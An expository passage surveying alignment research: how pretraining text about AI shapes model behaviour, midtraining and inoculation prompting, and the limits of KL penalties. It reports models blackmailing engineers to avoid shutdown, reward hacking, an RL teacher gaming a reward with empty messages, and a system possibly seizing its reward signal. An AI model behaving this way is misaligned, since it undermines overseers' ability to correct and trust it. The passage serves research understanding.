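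They also describe a possibility in between, in which post-training teaches the network to switch between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest.

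One experiment counts against the view that a post-trained model is still a pure simulator. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant an easy problem about dice, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin, which is not part of the Assistant's character. The researchers think the Assistant's preferences may simply leak into other text, but they consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning.

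Marks and colleagues also expect that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could create goals that don't come from the pretraining corpus. Networks have learned to play chess and Go far better than people without any human examples, so reinforcement learning doesn't need a character to start from. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had no impression that their account predicted behaviour less well afterwards, but they offer this as an intuition, not a measurement.

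Another weakness is that few observations of behaviour could refute the account. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would make, Marks and colleagues usually attribute it to the model failing to simulate a sensible character. They may be right, but this explanation lets the account fit evidence that would otherwise count against it. Changing the corpus and seeing whether the assistant changes is a stricter test.

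### Changing what the corpus says about AI

Models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic now believes the main cause in its own models was training text from the internet that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, 2026).

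*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's version of the post for general readers, explains why post-training had not removed the behaviour. Nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training at the time used ordinary chats that did not involve tools. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of such misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off. This is good evidence that chat training did not correct the behaviour, but it doesn't identify the documents that caused it.

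In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such documents by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model received ordinary data. For another, they removed most text about AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining corpus. Two more models received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film summaries. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

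The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations.

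| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, textbook situations | Covered situations after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary data had only a slight overall preference for the aligned actions. Removing text about AI made the model choose them more often, which supports Anthropic's suspicion about the corpus. Adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model was trained on very little text about AIs in high-stakes situations, whereas the added examples often described the tempting option and the reasons for rejecting it. Filtering also can't remove unwanted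 traits transmitted through innocuous-looking data.

Post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and then about 270,000 preference pairs narrowed the gap between the models with ordinary and good documents from 36 percentage points to 22. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

The documents about bad AI had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to find and suppress in post-training. But when they added the bad documents only at the very end, the misalignment rate was 74% before post-training and still 46% after. So a developer can't predict how the final assistant will behave just from how many documents about good and bad AI are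 in the corpus.

### How close the documents were to the test

The synthetic documents resembled the test closely. For each covered question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the aligned action. The result on the textbook questions shows that the model had not merely memorised answers, but those questions also had two options and concerned the same kinds of risk. More general material, including classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because a small model can't generalise from friendly behaviour in fiction to a decision about its own shutdown.

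In these experiments, the documents that worked best described which action an AI should take in thousands of particular situations, and somebody had to choose those actions. This supports the relocation objection. If documents portraying pleasant robots were enough, developers could improve the prior without knowing in detail what they wanted. Writing the detailed documents is still easier than writing a reward function, because a language model can do most of the writing from a list of scenarios.

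The size of the benefit also depends on which model is used for comparison. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to OLMo 3, a published model of similar size that was not trained on their documents. After its own post-training, OLMo 3 chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, close to the 13% for their best model. OLMo 3 differs from their models in many other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that better ordinary training can achieve much of the same improvement on this test.

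Adding the good documents reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, at about $35,000 a run, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to repeat the result with a more capable model. The researchers used three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. The third skipped this step. All three then had the same reasoning training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question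 answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action much more often than the earlier models had. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

OpenAI then used seven chat-based tests, including tests of deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, willingness to blackmail, and compliance with the company's rules for its models. The model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set, which may mean that the benefit comes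 more from training on text about alignment in general than from training on text about well-behaved AI in particular.

In the last group of tests, the models had to carry out tasks, including programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model with good documents did best at refusing to collude with other agents and to falsify logs, but worst on a task about checking long documents.

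| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion in the late versions | About 0.34 billion tokens |
| When the model read them | Throughout pretraining, or only near the end | After pretraining |
| Post-training | Example conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning training with reinforcement learning, none about safety |
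| Tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, chats and multi-step tasks |

Both studies found an effect on the questions they share, but they differ on how much it means. Tice and colleagues never tested long tasks because their models were too weak, so the models may have learned from the documents mainly how an AI should answer a question about a dilemma.

The amount of text is a less convincing explanation. Tice and colleagues needed only about 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of training to reduce misaligned choices from 45% to 1% before post-training, and OpenAI used about two thirds as many. OpenAI says its 340 million tokens may have been too few, and a larger model might need more. High initial scores left less room to improve, which could explain the small effect on the shared questions, but not why bad documents sometimes led to better behaviour than good ones.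 The remaining possible explanations are the reinforcement learning and the timing of the documents, and later experiments provide evidence about both.

### A few examples against 190 million tokens

In some conditions, developers can choose the prior by choosing the training documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. They showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. They also report that the method substantially reduced misconduct in agentic tests.

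Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the limits of this effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter with rules for sharing out the work or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

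In new cases where the charter and the lowest price favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model that had instead read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, so the difference in behavior came from the documents. This case has the same structure as the vase and rug hypotheses, and here the developers supplied the missing preference through the documents.

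Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, the profit-seeking model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

Only 2% of the examples distinguished between the motives, but all of those favoured profit, so a learner that followed Bayes' rule would probably have shifted towards profit too. The result is still a problem for developers, who can rarely guarantee that a large training set contains no rewarded misconduct. The model also continued to recite and endorse the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

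Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. Baines and colleagues tested this on a smaller model that answered without reasoning first. The documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. This fits OpenAI's result and makes reinforcement learning a plausible reason that the effect faded there.

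The documents also worked better when they contained examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. The method was weakest at teaching behaviour that developers can't demonstrate, which is what they would most like it to do.

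Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, mostly in one invented world, and note that leading companies may have better methods. Anthropic's results are more encouraging. According to Baines and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, improved behaviour in agentic tests unlike the training data, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. It may matter that Anthropic's documents were about principles while OpenAI's described fictional choices, but nobody has compared the two kinds under the same post-training.

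### Does it help to start earlier?

OpenAI's researchers suggested that documents might have a more lasting effect if a model read them earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflected in the first person on what it had just read, in light of a written constitution. One model saw the comments from the start of pretraining, and another saw them only at the end. Both trained on the same tokens, so only the timing differed.

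On moral dilemmas that the comments did not target, the model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model that got them only at the end. The latter did no better than a model trained without comments. With a smaller model and a fifth of the data, the difference between starting early and late was only about 4 points, so the advantage of starting early may grow with scale. For resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, comments at the end worked at least as well as comments from the start.

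Tice and colleagues found that late documents changed the pretrained model most. After post-training, though, the model trained on good documents throughout made misaligned choices least often, at 13%, compared with 15% for the model given them at the very end and 24% for the model given them only during midtraining. That model also received about ten times as many synthetic tokens as the other two, so Minder and colleagues' experiment is the better test of timing.

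Most of the early start's benefit on dilemmas disappeared when post-training used ordinary replies instead of replies to the same prompts in the style of the comments. Minder and colleagues' explanation is that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character the model has already learned. They also removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model that had seen the comments early still cited those articles about a fifth as often as it normally would, while a model without comments never did. Some of the assistant's values therefore came from pretraining.

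Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values in all the models, although the early ones kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. Minder and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that timing could explain OpenAI's weak effects, but another possible explanation is that OpenAI's post-training contained nothing to connect the assistant to the AI systems in the documents.

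### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also keep the prior and change what a training example implies about the assistant. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security lesson, a helpful assistant would write it about as readily as a malicious one. If both do so 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of malice stays at 0.1% however many examples follow. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

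This method is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on bad examples, then removed it afterwards. Emergent misalignment fell greatly in models from OpenAI and Alibaba, but the models kept the narrow habit of writing insecure code. A delivery robot trained this way would still break vases but would be less likely to turn against its owner in other ways.

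Inoculation leaves a gap, because the model may learn to be malicious only when a prompt resembles the training instruction in some way. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave inoculated models harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", and misaligned answers reappeared. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one during training. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) still describes inoculation as the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but treats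 this gap as a separate threat.

Choosing a better prior does not seem to provide the same defence. Tice and colleagues reported that their good documents failed to reduce emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a conference paper, compared two alignment-pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with one trained on unfiltered data. After training on bad examples without inoculation, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time. A strong inoculation prompt reduced this to 0.2% or 0.3%. The two methods did not interfere, but the prompt accounted for nearly all the reduction on this measure. Some of the protection remained when the researchers left the prompt in place during testing, which suggests that inoculation does more than hide the bad behaviour behind a trigger.

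*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to put the inoculation into the training documents. It trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find faults in their training environments. On a simple reading of the persona selection model, a model that believed this would no longer treat its own reward hacking as a sign of bad character. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, although a similar explanation in the training prompt had done so in earlier research. The model may have learned the claim without applying it to itself.

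To write this kind of prompt, the developer must also know that the training data reward something bad. The designer who forgot about vases would have had no reason to write one.

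## Does a safe prior stay safe under strong optimisation?

Suppose a designer obtains a good prior. She finds a courier who has never broken anything in a customer's home and never would, and trains a model to imitate him. She then trains the delivery robot on a flawed reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitator. If the penalty keeps the robot close to what the courier would do, the robot can stay safe despite some mistakes in the reward.

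Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that she can't rely on this once the robot is very good at finding reward. One reason is a property of the KL divergence. The other, which they find more worrying, concerns what a careful imitator has to predict in situations it has never seen.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Call the courier's policy $\tau$, the imitator $\pi_0$ and the robot's policy $\pi$. Training the imitator makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_0)$ small, because the imitator learns to give a high probability to whatever the courier does. The KL penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ small. But the designer wants $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ to be small, and the other two being small doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

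Cohen and colleagues prove it with coin flips. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, while the imitator's coin lands heads 0.5% of the time. The divergence of the trusted coin from the imitator's is then only 0.005 nats. If the robot's coin is identical to the imitator's, its divergence from the imitator's is zero, but its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because it sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

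An imitator that has watched the courier walk around 200 vases can easily give the next vase about a 0.5% chance of breaking. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts it at 1 in 202. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that chance. A robot that breaks the vase 5% of the time, ten times as often as the imitator, has a KL divergence from the imitator of only 0.07 nats.

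In familiar rooms, more data shrinks the problem. After a million careful walks, the same rule gives a chance of one in a million.

### What an imitator must allow for in new situations

The main theorem covers situations for which the courier has given no data. It uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the courier. The imitator starts with the simplicity prior that Armstrong and Mindermann examined, which halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its program. To predict the courier's next action, it averages the models' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

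Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the first delivery by boat. For every model $\nu$ of the courier, there is another program $\nu'$ that makes the same predictions as $\nu$ until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn nearly the maximum reward. The program for $\nu'$ is longer than the one for $\nu$ by at most

$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, $U$ is the reward to be maximised, $u$ is a number that encodes how much reward to aim for, and $d$ is the small amount of code needed to search for good actions and switch over when $E$ happens.

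Under the simplicity prior, $\nu'$ therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability of $\nu$. Until $E$ happens, the two make identical predictions, so observing the courier never changes their relative probabilities. When $E$ first happens, this is true of every model and its altered twin, so programs that now predict reward-maximising behaviour hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total probability. If $\pi^*$ is the policy they predict, the imitator $\pi_0$ gives every later sequence of actions $a$ a probability of at least

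$$\pi_0(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi^*(a)$$

Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence shows that $\pi^*$ is at most $\Delta$ bits from the imitator.

If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the robot can switch to maximising its flawed reward and diverge from the imitator by at most 69 nats over the rest of its working life. Over a million deliveries, that is 0.00007 nats per delivery. If the switch earns one extra point per delivery, a penalty would need a coefficient $\beta$ above about 14,000 to outweigh that gain, and with such a large coefficient the robot could learn almost nothing useful either. The robot can also wait without penalty, copying the imitator exactly until something new happens and departing from it afterwards.

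The bound doesn't depend on how many demonstrations the imitator has seen. More demonstrations only mean that the simplest event still to come takes slightly longer to describe, because simpler ones have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time.

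This last result is less alarming than it sounds, because its proof uses events of the form "it is now step $T$", where $T$ is an enormous number with a very short description, such as $10^{100}$. There is always such a number ahead, but the robot may not run long enough to reach it. Cohen and colleagues' practical argument is more persuasive. They point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

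The theorem also matters only if it is bad for a system to get nearly maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, since a capable enough system might get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and keeping people away from it. No real system runs this idealised imitator, which nobody can compute exactly.

Other measures of distance don't necessarily do better. Suppose the designer limits the total variation distance to 0.01 instead. The robot can then move 1% of its probability onto the action with the highest reward, even if the courier would never take it and the imitator copies him perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action the prior gives zero probability.

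### A teacher rewarded for a cheerful student

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real language models behave like the idealised imitator by using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. The original model wrote the student's lines. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the original model as its prior, wrote the teacher's. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

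Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient. Once the teacher found a strategy with high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation stayed within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 10 nats, the policy can always produce a kind of conversation that Mixtral produces once in 22,000, and with 20 nats, one that Mixtral produces once in 485 million.

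With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many more of them fit into 256 tokens, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to force complete silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

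Most of the divergence came at the beginning. After a few empty replies, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. This resembles the switch in the theorem, which also adds divergence only once, at the start. Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

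They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The more heavily optimised teacher usually lost.

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against untrained | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against untrained | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. This is a plausible guess about the training data, and if it is right, the trained policy is further from human teachers than from Mixtral. They also say that the experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The conversation wasn't an unprecedented event either. Mixtral may just be prone to continuing any repetition, and the silence would then reflect a weakness of that model rather than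 the caution of a good imitator. But a designer who relied on the penalty would have the same problem either way.

The argument may also explain a finding that Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023. As optimisation raises a language model's score on an imperfect reward model and moves it further from its reference policy, its true performance first rises and then falls.

### Rare but enormous errors in the reward

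A KL penalty can fail even when the imitator is a perfect copy of the courier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward $U = V + X$ into the true utility $V$ and an error $X$, and finds that whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the prior. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks at least as fast as some exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every such exponential.

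Suppose a fault in the scoring software can give the delivery robot $x$ extra points. The robot exploits the fault on a fraction $10/x$ of its deliveries and copies the prior on the rest, which raises its average reward by about 10 points. Raising the probability of an event from $q$ to a much larger $p$ adds roughly $p \log(p/q)$ nats of KL divergence from the prior, so the total depends on how likely the robot was to exploit the fault under the prior.

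| Points from the fault | Deliveries that exploit it | Divergence if the prior probability is $1/x^2$ | Divergence if the prior probability is $e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the prior, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the prior. This is possible because exploiting larger faults in the reward yields the same gain with less divergence from the prior, and the divergence needed shrinks towards zero. If the reward is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward.

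Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result catastrophic because the robot can earn an enormous reward while its true utility is no better than the prior's. This need not be a disaster, since a robot that copies a careful courier on 99,999 of 100,000 deliveries is careful nearly all the time. The harm depends on what it does on the remaining delivery. The KL divergence is an average, so it gives that delivery little weight. A quantilizer limits such harm better because it caps how much more likely each action can become than under the prior, but it may not achieve much good either. Kwa and colleagues show that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, selecting only outcomes above a reward threshold also stops improving true utility as the threshold rises, because the selected outcomes' high scores increasingly come from error.

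If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the designer weakens the penalty. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which would make them light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these in 1% of its outputs would be about 13 nats from the Llama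 model and would gain less than 0.03 points on average, so this was a poor way to exploit the reward model.

Current reward models therefore probably don't have this fault, and a designer can prevent it in future ones by capping the reward. Even with a heavy-tailed reward, training might not find the policies described in the proof. But the theorem shows that a small measured divergence doesn't prove that a policy does what its designer wants.

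### When the reference policy is too certain

The idealised imitator spreads its probability widely in new situations. A neural network trained on a few demonstrations can do the opposite, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found. Robots often choose actions from a continuous range, such as steering angles, and the reference policy is then usually a bell curve with a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$ that depend on the situation. If the robot's own mean is $\mu$, the KL divergence contains the term

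$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

A difference of 1 unit gives a penalty of 0.5 nats if $\sigma_0$ is 1, but 50 nats if $\sigma_0$ is 0.1. Rudner and colleagues found that $\sigma_0$ tends to collapse in situations far from the demonstrations, where the network has little reason to be confident and its mean is often poor. The penalty then forces the robot to copy the network's bad guesses. It also makes training unstable, because the updates grow in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$.

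They isolated the effect by training a simulated robot hand to open a door, using 25 expert demonstrations. The reference policies all had the same means, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in their estimates of uncertainty. With estimates from neural networks, the trained robots succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, so the penalty left them far below the policy they were supposed to improve on. Neither combining several networks nor setting a minimum variance fixed this. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, success rose to nearly 100%.

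The Gaussian process also needed few demonstrations, doing as well with one as with 15 on a simulated running task. Its main drawback is computing time, which rose from 12 to about 47 seconds per round of training with 15,000 data points.

This remedy is good for learning, but it doesn't answer Cohen and colleagues. A wide bell curve in unfamiliar situations weakens the penalty there, so the robot can explore and follow the reward. That helps if the reward is right, but if it is flawed, unfamiliar situations are where the designer most needs protection. A narrow curve would restrain the robot, but only by tying it to guesses about what the courier would do. The KL penalty can't separately represent that nobody knows what the courier would do.

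Roboticists can also give control to the prior when the learned policy is unsure. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) consider the safety guarantees of KL penalties too limited for a robot that is still learning. Their system combines a learned policy with a cautious hand-written controller and gives more influence to whichever is less uncertain, so the controller dominates in unfamiliar situations. They tested it on real robots in navigation and reaching tasks. Like SOOPER's fallback policy, the controller must be safe wherever it takes over. The learned policy must also be more uncertain in unfamiliar situations, and Rudner and colleagues' results suggest that neural networks are often bad at this.

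### How recent training recipes use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base policy. That no longer accurately describes how developers train models to reason. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ widely, and many omit the penalty.

Some researchers keep the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) uses a standard penalty, but notes that it grows with every token and so could discourage long reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty keeps training stable and the model's answers varied. The penalty gradually came to dominate training, so the researchers periodically reset the reference policy to let the model keep changing. They argue that the usual case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that have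 had no supervised fine-tuning.

Other recipes weaken the penalty or vary it. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, but a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks but worse on general ones, so its method adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of each problem. *FG-ExPO* (2026) weakens the penalty when the model fails on a batch of problems and strengthens it when the model succeeds.

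A third group drops the penalty. *DAPO* did so in March 2025, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a coefficient of zero. *Frontier Learning* (September 2026) also uses zero, except in its longest runs, which use 0.0001 for stability. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL term. In their own experiments, smaller coefficients gave higher scores when the model trained on its own latest answers, and removing the penalty worked best on a code-reasoning task. The penalty did help in asynchronous training, a faster method in which the model learns from answers written by older versions of itself.

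These are only some of the published recipes, and the largest developers may do something different. In most of these recipes, the penalty serves to keep training stable or preserve general skills, and it could do little to counter a flawed reward. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.0001$, one extra point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, while a behaviour with a prior probability of one in a billion adds only about 21 nats. With a coefficient of zero, the prior is only a starting point, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the model may then forget much of what it had learned.

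Even a substantial penalty may not stop a model from collapsing onto a few shortcuts. *ARMOR* (2026) examined models late in training, using the best policy so far as the reference. The penalty discourages a model from doing things that the reference rarely does, but not from giving up most of what the reference does. The model therefore incurs little penalty for the collapse if the reference already takes those shortcuts sometimes. Mixtral's silent teacher is a similar case.

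Developers who drop the penalty rely more on the reward, and less on the prior, to specify the behaviour they want. "DAPO" uses a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, instead of a learned reward model, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. A reward limited to these two values can't have the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it can still have loopholes. The visual-spatial project rewarded correctly formatted answers, and its models sometimes left the required reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some models padded their answers with more empty sections.

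### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the penalty and replace the imitator. Their remedy uses a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had described in 2022. Instead of averaging over all models of the courier, it keeps a set of plausible ones, $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a)$$

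To form the set, the imitator ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps a model if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses $\alpha$. If the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose the courier has always walked around vases, and the robot now meets a glass table for the first time. The robot assigns 70% probability to a model in which he is careful only with vases and would push past the table 90% of the time. It assigns the other 30% to the correct model, in which he is careful with everything fragile and would never push past the table. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would push past the table 63% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the pessimistic imitator keeps both models, so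 it never pushes past the table, goes around it 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 90%.

The guarantee follows in one line. If the true model of the courier, $\mu$, is in the set, then $\nu_\alpha(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every action, because a minimum can't exceed any member of the set. Lowering the reference probabilities can only increase the divergence, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha)$$

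A robot that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the courier. With this imitator, unlike the ordinary one, the robot will never do anything the courier would never do, however much reward the action would earn.

The true model has to be in the set, however, and this is where the choice of prior returns. Two conditions are needed. The true model must be among those that the designer considered, and the threshold must satisfy

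$$\alpha < \delta\, w(\mu)$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The true model then stays in the set forever with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. In the example of the glass table, a designer who chose $\alpha = 0.4$ would have excluded the correct model, and the robot would have pushed past the table 90% of the time without asking anyone.

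A designer needs to know much less to meet these conditions than to choose the right reward. She only has to know that the true model's prior probability is above some minimum, not which model is true. If she sets $\alpha$ too low, the robot asks for help more often than necessary but remains safe.

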